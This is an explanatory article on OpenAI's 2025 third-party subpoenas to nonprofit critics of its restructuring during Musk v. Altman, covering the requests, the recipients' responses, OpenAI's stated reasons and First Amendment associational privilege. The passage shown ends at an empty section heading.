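# OpenAI's 2025 subpoenas to nonprofit critics of its restructuring

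## The lawsuit and the power to subpoena outsiders

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure. It issued the subpoenas as a defendant in *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. None of the nonprofits was a party to the case. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk or other competitors were funding or directing its critics. Recipients, outside lawyers and some current and former OpenAI staff called the demands overbroad or intimidating.

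### OpenAI's structure and the plan to change it

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Donations paid for the early research and came to $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, according to OpenAI (2024) in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. By 2019 its leaders estimated they would need about $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so they set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could take profits up to a fixed cap, with anything above it going to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole organisation.

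In the same post, from late December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It said it needed the change to raise capital, because investors putting in billions wanted ordinary shares rather than capped ones. The contentious part was who would be in charge afterwards. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own stock in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

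Critics objected that the nonprofit would lose control and might lose charitable wealth. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the plan, describes the December version as a typical public benefit corporation beside a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. On the loss of wealth, the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton noted that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits because it was a nonprofit. If the nonprofit now gave up its stake and its control for too little, private investors would gain value that the public had helped to pay for.

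OpenAI could not decide on its restructuring alone. It is chartered in Delaware and headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states must make sure that charitable assets serve charitable purposes, the local news site Piedmont Exedra explained. Either attorney general could go to court over a deal that did not meet that requirement.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed its plan to end nonprofit control, as O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation and the caps on profit would still be removed, but the nonprofit would keep control and hold a large block of shares. OpenAI (2025) said in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* that it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. It completed the restructuring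 in October 2025, so the subpoenas went out while the terms were still open and critics could still try to persuade the attorneys general.

### Musk v. Altman up to August 2025

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. He first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, withdrew that case in June, a day before a scheduled hearing, and filed the federal case on 5 August. By November 2024 the federal case had grown to twenty-six claims. Musk's AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, had joined him as plaintiffs, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had become a defendant. The case centred on Musk's donations of more than $44 million. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken the money on the promise of a charity and then used it to build a business.

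On 29 November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would hold things still until trial. He wanted the judge to stop four things:

- an alleged demand that OpenAI's investors stay away from its competitors;
- overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft;
- OpenAI's dealings with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest;
- the conversion to a for-profit enterprise.

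Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 February 2025. She called the dispute "billionaires vs. billionaires" and questioned why anyone would give so much money without a written contract (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion*).

In February 2025, six days after the hearing and before the judge had ruled, Musk's lawyer, acting for xAI and a group of investors, sent OpenAI's board a $97.375 billion offer for all the nonprofit's assets. The board unanimously rejected the offer within the week.

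Gonzalez Rogers refused all four requests on 4 March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She rejected three for lack of evidence or because the plaintiffs had no legal right to bring them. The fourth, to block the conversion, was a closer call. Musk could show emails about OpenAI's charitable aims but no contract or deed of gift, and she called his chance of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction. She added in a footnote that his own bid for the assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm. But she also wrote that if a trust existed, stopping a breach of it would be in the public interest, and she offered an early trial on that claim.

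Some commentators who worried about AI safety took the public-interest passages in the decision as a signal that the judge disapproved of the conversion. A pseudonymous blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum replied in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* that every one of those passages depends on the "if". That seems the better reading, since the judge said that the remaining factors were derivative of the first. OpenAI (2025) welcomed the decision and described the lawsuit as an attempt to slow down a competitor.

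OpenAI made the same accusation formally on 9 April 2025, when it filed two counterclaims against Musk and xAI in the same lawsuit. One is for unfair competition under California law, and the other is for interference with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. Both rest on the February 2025 bid, which OpenAI (2025) called a sham. It alleged that the offer letter came with no evidence of financing, that none of the investors had examined the business, and that the price was a joking reference to a character in a science fiction novel. One backer, Ron Baron, had committed only $5 million and suggested on television that the point was to obtain "discovery", the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence before trial.

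OpenAI described the bid as part of "a campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation" by Musk. It also listed his posts on X, a demand for corporate records, the abandoned state lawsuit, letters urging the two attorneys general to act, and his support in March 2023 for a six-month moratorium on developing more advanced AI.

OpenAI's counterclaims do not name any nonprofit as part of this campaign. The closest reference is to Musk's support for the moratorium. A nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had organised the open letter calling for it, but OpenAI did not mention the institute. OpenAI also said that some participants in the bid remained unidentified, but it described the group as private investors. So if OpenAI suspected in April that Musk was working through advocacy groups, it had not yet said so in its claims.

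On 1 May 2025, the judge dismissed some of Musk's claims, including false advertising, but let others proceed, including fraud. After OpenAI's announcement of 5 May, Musk's lawyer said the suit would continue. It went on until May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

### Encode and its amicus brief

One of the nonprofits, Encode, had already appeared in the case. Encode is a youth-led advocacy group founded by Sneha Revanur, and at the end of 2024 it counted more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. It works on deepfakes, children's safety online and the risks of more powerful AI, and much of its work is on legislation. In 2025 that included SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents, and that protects employees who raise concerns. The state legislature debated the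 bill through the summer, while OpenAI was sending its subpoenas, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

On 27 December 2024, Encode asked the court's permission to file an amicus brief, in which a non-party offers the court argument or information on a question in the case. Musk's side consented, but OpenAI did not. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supports only the part of Musk's motion that concerned the restructuring, not his antitrust complaints. Encode also declared in it that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that nobody except Encode or its counsel had paid for it. The declaration is directly relevant to OpenAI's later suspicions, but it covers only this brief, not Encode's funding in general.

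Encode's argument rested mainly on Delaware law. Directors of a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the public benefit against the stockholders' financial interests, and under the statute they owe members of the public no duty on account of that benefit. Encode therefore argued that moving control from a charity's board to a public benefit corporation's board would end the "fiduciary duty to humanity" that OpenAI advertised.

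Encode gave two examples of what might be lost. First, OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Encode asked how a company that owed its investors a return could lawfully keep that promise. Second, Altman had written in an October 2022 text message that the existing structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. The brief closes with a bolder claim, that control over AGI is a charitable asset no amount of money could replace. That claim depends on accepting OpenAI's own predictions about AGI, as Encode openly did.

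All of this criticism concerned the December 2024 plan. The May 2025 revision addressed much of it by leaving the nonprofit in control, though directors of the new corporation would still have to weigh shareholders' interests.

Encode (2024) announced the brief with supporting statements from Hinton and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, spoke for the organisation. OpenAI later subpoenaed both him and Encode.

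The court accepted Encode's brief. In May 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees also asked to file a brief against the conversion, but the judge refused because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues then before her. In *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought Encode had succeeded because it offered a perspective instead of first-hand facts, but another replied that Encode's brief was mostly policy argument with opinion polls attached. Timing probably mattered too, because Encode wrote when the judge had to consider the public interest to decide on the injunction, and by May she had already decided.

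### How a third-party subpoena works

Filing an amicus brief does not make an organisation a party to a lawsuit, but the parties can still demand evidence from it, as they can from any outsider, with a third-party subpoena. This is a legal demand for documents or testimony from someone who is not a party to the case. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these subpoenas.

A lawyer for one of the parties writes and signs the subpoena, and no judge has to approve it first. Courts once issued subpoenas by specific order. Later, court clerks gave lawyers signed blanks, and since 1991 the rule has let lawyers issue subpoenas themselves, as officers of the court. If the lawyer wants documents, the subpoena lists the categories, usually in numbered paragraphs, each of which is a request for production. The lawyer must first send a copy to the other parties. Then any adult who is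 not a party may deliver the subpoena anywhere in the United States.

Although a private lawyer wrote the subpoena, it carries the court's authority, and a recipient who disobeys it without adequate excuse risks being held in contempt. *The Basics of Responding to Third-Party Subpoenas in Federal Court*, a guide from the law firm Potter Anderson, lists three defences against a demand for documents. The recipient can send a written objection, ask a court to quash or modify the subpoena, or ask for a protective order.

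The written objection is the simplest option, because it goes to the lawyer who issued the subpoena and not to a court. It must arrive within 14 days of service, or by the deadline for compliance if that is sooner. After that, the recipient doesn't have to hand over the disputed material unless a judge orders it. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Filing an objection or a notice of intent*, the burden of seeking that order shifts to the issuer. An objection does not work against a demand for testimony, so the recipient has to file a motion to quash instead.

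The issuer can then negotiate narrower requests, drop the matter, or file a motion to compel, which asks a court to order the recipient to hand over the withheld material. Rule 45 does not itself require negotiation, but courts commonly expect lawyers to confer before bringing a discovery dispute to a judge. The issuer must file the motion in the federal court for the district where the recipient has to comply, which may be far from the court hearing the lawsuit. That court can transfer the motion to the court hearing the lawsuit if the recipient agrees or the circumstances are exceptional. Any order to produce the material must protect the outsider from significant expense.

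The party and lawyer responsible for a subpoena must "take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense" on the recipient. A court that finds a breach must impose a sanction, which can include the recipient's legal fees. When a recipient asks in time, the court must also quash or modify a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or demands privileged material. Discovery must also be relevant to the claims and defences in the case and proportional to its needs. The protection this gives in practice is less certain, since Law360's *Does Rule 45 Protect Nonparties From Undue Burden?* (2018) found that courts apply these tools inconsistently.

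Courts also apply these limits only when somebody asks. If the recipient objects and the issuer does not pursue the matter, no judge considers whether the subpoena was too broad. The recipient still has to find a lawyer and answer within two weeks, which strains a small nonprofit's budget far more than a large company's.

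## What the subpoenas demanded and how recipients answered

Two of the organisations that OpenAI subpoenaed had few staff to respond. Encode had three full-time employees, and The Midas Project, which monitors the practices of AI companies, had only its founder, Tyler Johnston.

### The recipients

In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) counted at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed subpoenas by 20 October 2025. OpenAI separately subpoenaed at least three people who worked for them: Calvin, Johnston and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and several other small groups faced complaints as well as subpoenas from OpenAI.

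Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, matched four of the nonprofits to the campaigns they had joined. He did this in posts that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Page was on the critics' side, having collaborated on the Not For Private Gain letter, but the campaigns are public and his list is easy to check.

| Recipient | What it had done about the restructuring | Role in *Musk v. Altman* |
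|---|---|---|
| Encode, and Calvin personally | Argued in court against the December 2024 plan; joined Not For Private Gain and the open letter to OpenAI | Not a party; filed an amicus brief |
| The Midas Project, and Johnston personally | Co-released The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on how the company had changed; organised the open letter | Not a party; filed no amicus brief |
| Ekō | Ran an online campaign to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Not a party; filed no amicus brief |
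| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Joined Not For Private Gain | Not a party; filed no amicus brief |
| San Francisco Foundation | Asked for independent governance of OpenAI's charitable assets | Not a party |
| Future of Life Institute, and Tegmark personally | Field counts it among the plan's critics; its main work is on large-scale risks from AI | Not a party |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Criticised the move to a for-profit business model | Not a party |

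More than 10,000 people signed the open letter in the table, which called on OpenAI to be transparent about the restructuring. OpenAI asked about the letter by name.

### The nine requests

Calvin described his subpoena in a thread on X on 10 October 2025. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by publishing all nine requests for production, so that people could "judge for themselves what this was really focused on". These requests are the most detailed evidence of what OpenAI wanted. Kwon called the document the subpoena to Encode, but several requests distinguish "You" from "ENCODE", so it was probably the one addressed to Calvin personally.

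Three of the requests concern only Musk, his affiliated entities and people acting for them:

- **Request 1** covers any part they played in the formation of Encode.
- **Request 4** covers any gift, grant, loan or investment from Musk or his entities to Calvin or Encode, including money they had only considered giving.
- **Request 8** covers any involvement they had in the open letter.

A group with no connection to Musk can answer all of these in a sentence, by stating that it has no such documents.

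OpenAI widened requests 2 and 3 to include the Future of Life Institute, Meta and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into the February 2025 bid, which may explain OpenAI's interest in Meta. Request 2 covers any involvement by these people and organisations in what Encode did or said about OpenAI or the lawsuit, including its lobbying. Request 3 covers every communication with them on those subjects. Like Encode, the Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group working on AI risk. If someone at Encode had emailed the institute about the restructuring, request 3 would cover the email even if Musk had nothing to do with it.

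In Request 5, OpenAI asked for the name of everyone who had ever given Encode money, with the amount and date of each contribution. This request has no link to Musk. Its wording is a little less demanding than elsewhere, because OpenAI asked for documents "sufficient to show" the funding rather than every document about it. Encode could have answered with a list of donors, so the burden was more in disclosing the information than in finding it.

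In request 6, OpenAI asked for all documents and communications about its own governance or structure, and about any change to them. For a group campaigning on the restructuring, this covered nearly all records of the campaign, including drafts, internal strategy, and conversations with officials and allies.

Request 7, which became the most contentious, covers all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI. Musk's involvement appears after the word "including", as an example, so the request isn't limited to documents about him. Calvin would have had to hand over a text message to a legislator about a clause of the bill even if nobody had mentioned Musk.

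Request 9 covers the February 2025 bid and any other bid, actual or contemplated, for all or part of OpenAI. As worded, it also extends beyond Musk, though an advocacy group would probably have little to produce. Thezvi thought OpenAI would find nothing.

Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. None of the nine requests mentions these groups, but he described the effect accurately, because requests 6 and 7 apply no matter whom he had been talking to.

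### What OpenAI asked the others

Kwon later published Johnston's subpoena too, and correctly pointed out that it does not mention SB 53, but it contains most of the other broad demands. OpenAI asked for all of The Midas Project's funding sources, all documents about OpenAI's governance, structure and possible changes to either, and documents about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit entity. It also asked narrower questions about Musk and Meta. The Midas Project received an identical 15-page subpoena.

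Johnston wrote that this was, "practically speaking", a demand for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He dropped that qualification in a later interview, reported by Futurism, saying that OpenAI had asked about each former employee his group had talked to and what the group had told them. Some press coverage left it out too. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, for example, lists communications with journalists and lawmakers as though OpenAI had asked for them in those words. Johnston's first version is more careful. Like Calvin, he was describing who would appear in the documents if he complied in full.

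The Midas Project's source material for The OpenAI Files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, Field reported, and its records of the open letter contained private information about the signers. If Johnston had produced everything requested, OpenAI would have learned which former employees had spoken to the group.

OpenAI also reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for all documents and communications concerning two California bills other than SB 53: SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit.

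The San Francisco Foundation received a few specific questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, told Field that OpenAI also wanted everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure and governance. She called this "clearly a fishing expedition" to learn the foundation's strategy. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, described the subpoenas his organisation received as "quite broad", like those to Encode and others.

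Page found that the subpoenas to Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology all demanded all documents about OpenAI's governance and information about all funders. OpenAI also asked some recipients about particular bills. For example, it asked Encode's lawyer about SB 53, which Encode had worked on. This suggests that whoever drafted the requests tailored them, at least in part, to each group's work.

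### How OpenAI delivered the subpoenas

OpenAI served its two subpoenas on Encode and Calvin in early August 2025, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin wrote that he and his wife had just sat down to dinner on a Tuesday night when a sheriff's deputy knocked on the door with his subpoena. He told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

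The deputy became one of the most repeated details of the story, and Kwon disputed what it implied. He said he had checked with OpenAI's outside law firm, which had used its standard vendor for delivering documents, and that deputies commonly work part-time delivering legal papers. He also said someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time for him to accept the papers, "so it should not have been a surprise".

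Kwon's explanation of the deputy's visit is plausible. Any adult outside the case can deliver a subpoena, so a deputy at the door does not mean that a court or the police had taken OpenAI's side. Someone who opened the door to a deputy might still naturally be alarmed, whoever was paying for the visit. The phone call is harder to assess, because Kwon was passing on what others had told him and Calvin did not mention a call in his thread. Even if there was a call, it would not settle whether OpenAI needed to send a personal subpoena to Calvin's home when it had already served his employer.

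Calvin objected to the visit to his home and the demand for his private messages. He wrote that OpenAI had also sent a subpoena to Encode's corporate address, asking about its funders and any communications with Musk. If it had stopped there, he said, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith".

Johnston's subpoenas followed on 19 August. He was travelling in California when his roommate texted that a man was at their door in Oklahoma with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a process server from a local firm, Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston eventually received both subpoenas by email.

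Tegmark also received his personal subpoena in August, but OpenAI did not serve the Future of Life Institute until 2 October, after Newsom had signed SB 53. Most of the known deliveries took place in the summer.

### How the subpoenas became public

The San Francisco Standard, which spoke to Calvin, reported on the subpoenas in September 2025. It described requests about Musk's involvement in founding Encode and about communications with Musk and Zuckerberg. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* picked up the story and presented the subpoenas as a hunt for a conspiracy backed by Musk and Zuckerberg. This coverage made the demands look fairly narrow. From it, thezvi had assumed that OpenAI was asking only about links to Musk or Zuckerberg, but concluded in October that the facts were "substantially worse".

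The difference was the request about SB 53, which Calvin publicized in his thread of 10 October, eleven days after Newsom signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he had waited because he did not want the story during the negotiations to become "about Encode and OpenAI fighting, rather than about the merits of the bill".

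Calvin's second reason was a recent LinkedIn post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, which said the company had "worked to improve" SB 53. Calvin thought this badly misrepresented what had happened. During the negotiations, OpenAI had written to Newsom's office urging the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements of the law. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

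Johnston responded to Calvin's thread the same day with his own account. OpenAI had publicised "listening sessions" as a way of hearing from civil society about the restructuring. Johnston wrote that when his group organised an open letter with many of the same organisations, OpenAI instead sent legal demands about it.

He also noted that the subpoenas arrived in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware were due to decide on the restructuring. He suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to overwhelm its critics with paperwork, or to learn whom it needed to "buy off", but his only evidence for either motive was the timing and the breadth of the requests. The timing also fits the lawsuit's schedule. According to Kwon, discovery had closed by 10 October, so a party that wanted documents from outsiders had to request them around the time OpenAI did.

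The attention put Encode in an awkward position. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, had to decide how hard to push back against a company she would be negotiating with for years, Qureshi noted after interviewing her in May 2026.

### How the recipients answered

Encode denied the connection OpenAI was looking for. "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him," Calvin wrote of Musk, adding that Musk was not behind SB 53 either. Calvin had already told the San Francisco Standard that the documents about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist.

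Encode formally declined to produce anything. Calvin gave slightly different accounts of the grounds. In his thread, he wrote that OpenAI had no legal right to the information and that "we submitted an objection explaining why we would not be providing our private communications". He told Goldman that Encode had replied that it would not hand over documents because Musk does not fund it. The two accounts are consistent if they concern different requests. The lack of Musk funding answers request 4, but Encode needed a legal objection to refuse the demand for every document about SB 53.

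Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to the objection, but Kwon wrote that OpenAI's lawyers had "interacted with Nathan's counsel and by all accounts the exchanges were civil and professional". Kwon said that Encode's side had denied having some of the materials and refused to respond on others, and that discovery had since closed.

These statements could both be true, since Kwon did not say that OpenAI had answered the objection and Calvin did not say that the lawyers had never been in contact. The lawyers may have spoken before or while Encode objected, and OpenAI may then have let the matter drop. Kwon and Calvin also both described the response as part denial and part refusal. They agree that Encode kept its documents, and Kwon complained that most of OpenAI's questions "still haven't been answered".

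Johnston found a lawyer, compared notes with other recipients, and learned that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. By 20 October, Field reported, he had avoided handing over the full range of documents "for now". Like Calvin, he said he would have had no trouble with a narrower question. If OpenAI had asked only whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He added that The Midas Project's public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, so if Musk was paying for it, "he'd have to be very thrifty about it".

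The San Francisco Foundation had answered the question about Musk before OpenAI subpoenaed it. Bell said the foundation's staff had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier to ask for details of the restructuring, which they did not get. At that meeting, the foundation told OpenAI that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

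## OpenAI's reasons and whether the requests fit them

OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation despite that denial. It gave its reasons for subpoenaing critics mainly through Kwon, in October 2025 posts that thezvi reproduced, and through Ann O'Leary, one of its lawyers.

### OpenAI's case

Kwon began with the lawsuit, writing that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. He said Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in Musk's support and had not fully disclosed its funding. He found it odd that a safety organisation would side with Musk, and said this raised "legitimate questions about what is going on". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon thought a group that enters a lawsuit should expect the usual legal process, and can say so if it has nothing relevant.

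Kwon then extended the argument to groups that had filed nothing. He said that after Musk sued, several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. On the breadth of the requests, Kwon said that "all documents" is standard language, and that the lawyers then object, negotiate and narrow what the recipient has to produce. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

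According to The Decoder, O'Leary said the main goal was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". A donor who owns part of a rival AI company could profit if the restructuring failed, and an official listening to a charity's objections might reasonably want to know about that conflict of interest.

OpenAI's suspicion had some basis. Musk owned a competitor, had bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025, and had urged the attorneys general to act. If he had also been paying apparently independent charities to lobby the same officials, that would have supported OpenAI's counterclaims accusing him of a campaign of harassment. OpenAI had also voiced the suspicion before it issued the subpoenas. In May 2025 its lawyers told California's attorney general that its most powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false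 narrative" for commercial reasons.

### What connected the recipients to Musk

The Future of Life Institute is the only recipient with a well-documented donation from Musk. In 2015, ten years before the subpoenas, he gave it $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). According to the institute's *Finances* page, it has since received more than 1,500 donations, and its largest donor "by far" is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift serves partly as an endowment. In 2024 the institute spent about $17 million, raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors, and took the rest from its endowment. Musk therefore probably funded little of its work by 2025.

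Encode may have an indirect link to Musk. An article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says that Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute and that Musk is an adviser to the institute. This is a weak source, but the funding is plausible because the institute spends about half its budget on grants to other organisations. Such funding might also explain why OpenAI named the institute in requests 2 and 3. It would be consistent with Calvin's statement that Musk does not fund Encode, but it would give OpenAI some reason to ask.

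OpenAI had also filed a complaint against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, but its evidence about that group was much weaker. The coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it.

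OpenAI has not published evidence of any link between Musk and The Midas Project, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) or the San Francisco Foundation. Page said that Encode, The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had all criticised Musk in public. This criticism doesn't rule out secret funding from Musk, but it makes it less likely.

### Page's objections

Page compared Kwon's reasons with the list of recipients. He wrote that Encode was not a party to the case and had only filed an amicus brief giving its view on whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest. Nonprofits often do this, and he called it "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. He joked that he expected OpenAI to subpoena Delaware's attorney general next, since she had filed an amicus brief too.

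He was right that Encode did not take on a party's obligations by filing a brief. But this matters less than he suggested, because a party can subpoena any outsiders who have relevant evidence, whether or not they filed a brief. For the same reason, Kwon could not justify the subpoena just by pointing to the brief and still had to explain why Encode's documents were relevant.

Page also argued that OpenAI could have learned who was funding Encode's effort by reading the brief, which is only partly true. Encode's declaration of who paid for the brief shows whether Musk had commissioned it, but Encode would not have had to list any donor who paid for its salaries and rent. Kwon was therefore right that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, though US charities generally don't have to name their donors publicly.

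Page's best evidence was the choice of recipients, since The Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had campaigned on the restructuring but filed nothing in the case. LASST did have some connection to the lawsuit, because Tyler Whitmer of LASST was one of the lawyers on Encode's brief. Still, Kwon said OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project because the group had campaigned on the restructuring.

Opposing the restructuring is weak evidence of working for Musk, because many people opposed it for their own reasons. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, replied to Kwon that most people working on AI safety were sceptical of the change. If that is right, Encode's support for part of Musk's motion can be explained without any tie to him.

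Page said there is no general legal right to know who funds one's critics, but he conceded that Musk is different because of the counterclaims. In his view, OpenAI was entitled to evidence from outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were "narrowly tailored and well-founded".

Several of the nine requests to Calvin are reasonably narrow, such as those about Musk's role in founding Encode, his donations and his involvement in the open letter. Even thezvi, who was scathing about most of the requests, called the one about Musk's donations "relatively well-scoped". The requests for all funders, all documents about OpenAI's governance and all documents about SB 53 are too broad, because they cover material that has nothing to do with Musk. OpenAI's basis for asking at all is more doubtful, because little connected most recipients to Musk.

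O'Leary's argument would justify requesting the name of every funder, since any of them might own shares in a competitor. But OpenAI brought its counterclaims against Musk and xAI, not against competitors in general. Her point is a reasonable argument for charities to be more open about their donors, but a much weaker one for using this lawsuit to force disclosure.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, went further than Page, telling Field it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, especially when the links were so speculative. Page's view of relevance seems more persuasive, because secret payments to critics could be part of a harassment campaign. But according to Reuters, the judge had let the counterclaims proceed in August on the basis of Musk's press statements, social media posts, legal claims and the bid. Secret payments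 would have added a new kind of conduct to that list.

### Whether OpenAI opposed SB 53

Kwon's claim about SB 53 is correct in a narrow sense. OpenAI opposed California's earlier AI safety bill outright, putting "OPPOSE" in the subject line of its 2024 letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)*. Its letter to Newsom of 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), was more diplomatic. In it, Lehane did not name SB 53 and presented his proposal as a way to harmonise state rules with federal and international ones.

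The proposal would nevertheless have weakened the bill considerably for OpenAI. Companies could have complied by signing either the European Union's code of practice or a federal safety agreement. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the code, and it had already committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it could have complied without doing anything more. In a summary published the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules". Kwon's phrase, "comments for harmonization", accurately describes how Lehane framed the letter but leaves out the effect the change would have had.

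None of this explains why OpenAI wanted Encode's documents about SB 53. Kwon said OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's work on the lawsuit and the bill. That could justify asking about funding, but OpenAI asked for every document and communication about SB 53, which was not at issue in the lawsuit. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the bill protected whistleblowers and Encode's messages about it involved some former OpenAI employees.

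### Donors, strategy and the First Amendment

Even when a request is relevant, an advocacy group may be able to refuse it under associational privilege, a First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of its supporters and internal communications. The privilege is based on the Supreme Court's decision in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama was trying to stop the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from operating in the state, and a state court ordered the group to hand over its members' names and addresses. The NAACP refused, and the court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP, which had shown that members whose names became public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence.

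The privilege also applies when a private party demands the information, because a court order would force the group to disclose it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, explained how this works in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010). Opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage had asked for internal messages from the campaign that promoted the ban. The court blocked the request using a two-step test:

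1. The group must show that disclosure would plausibly discourage people from joining it or taking part in its work.
2. The side that wants the documents must then show that they are highly relevant, that it has drawn its request carefully, and that it can't get the information elsewhere.

The second step is stricter than the ordinary relevance standard for discovery. But the court protected only private messages among the people who shaped the campaign's strategy, not messages the campaign had sent to voters to persuade them.

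In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. The state said it needed the names to investigate fraud, but it had hardly used them for that. The Court held that a demand for donors' names must be narrowly tailored to its purpose, even if the state promises to keep them confidential. The case concerned a rule for all charities that raise money in California, so it applies to a single subpoena only by analogy.

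Under these decisions, OpenAI would have struggled to defend its request for all of Encode's funders. It had separately asked about any money that came "directly or indirectly" from Musk, so the full list would mostly have added people unconnected to him. OpenAI could have replied that Encode might not know who was behind an intermediary, and offered to let only its outside lawyers see the names. That might have helped, but the Ninth Circuit said in *Perry* that confidentiality reduces the harm without removing it.

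The SB 53 request covers Encode's internal discussions about how to pass the bill and Calvin's messages to legislators. The internal discussions are very similar to the campaign messages in *Perry*, and OpenAI would have struggled to show that they were highly relevant to a lawsuit about its own structure. The messages to legislators are less clearly privileged, because Calvin was writing to people outside Encode, though a judge could still have found them irrelevant.

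Encode would also have needed some evidence that disclosure would discourage people from working with it. The analysis might have been different for The Midas Project, because judges in Oklahoma, which is under a different appeals court, don't have to follow *Perry*.

### What is normal and what is disputed

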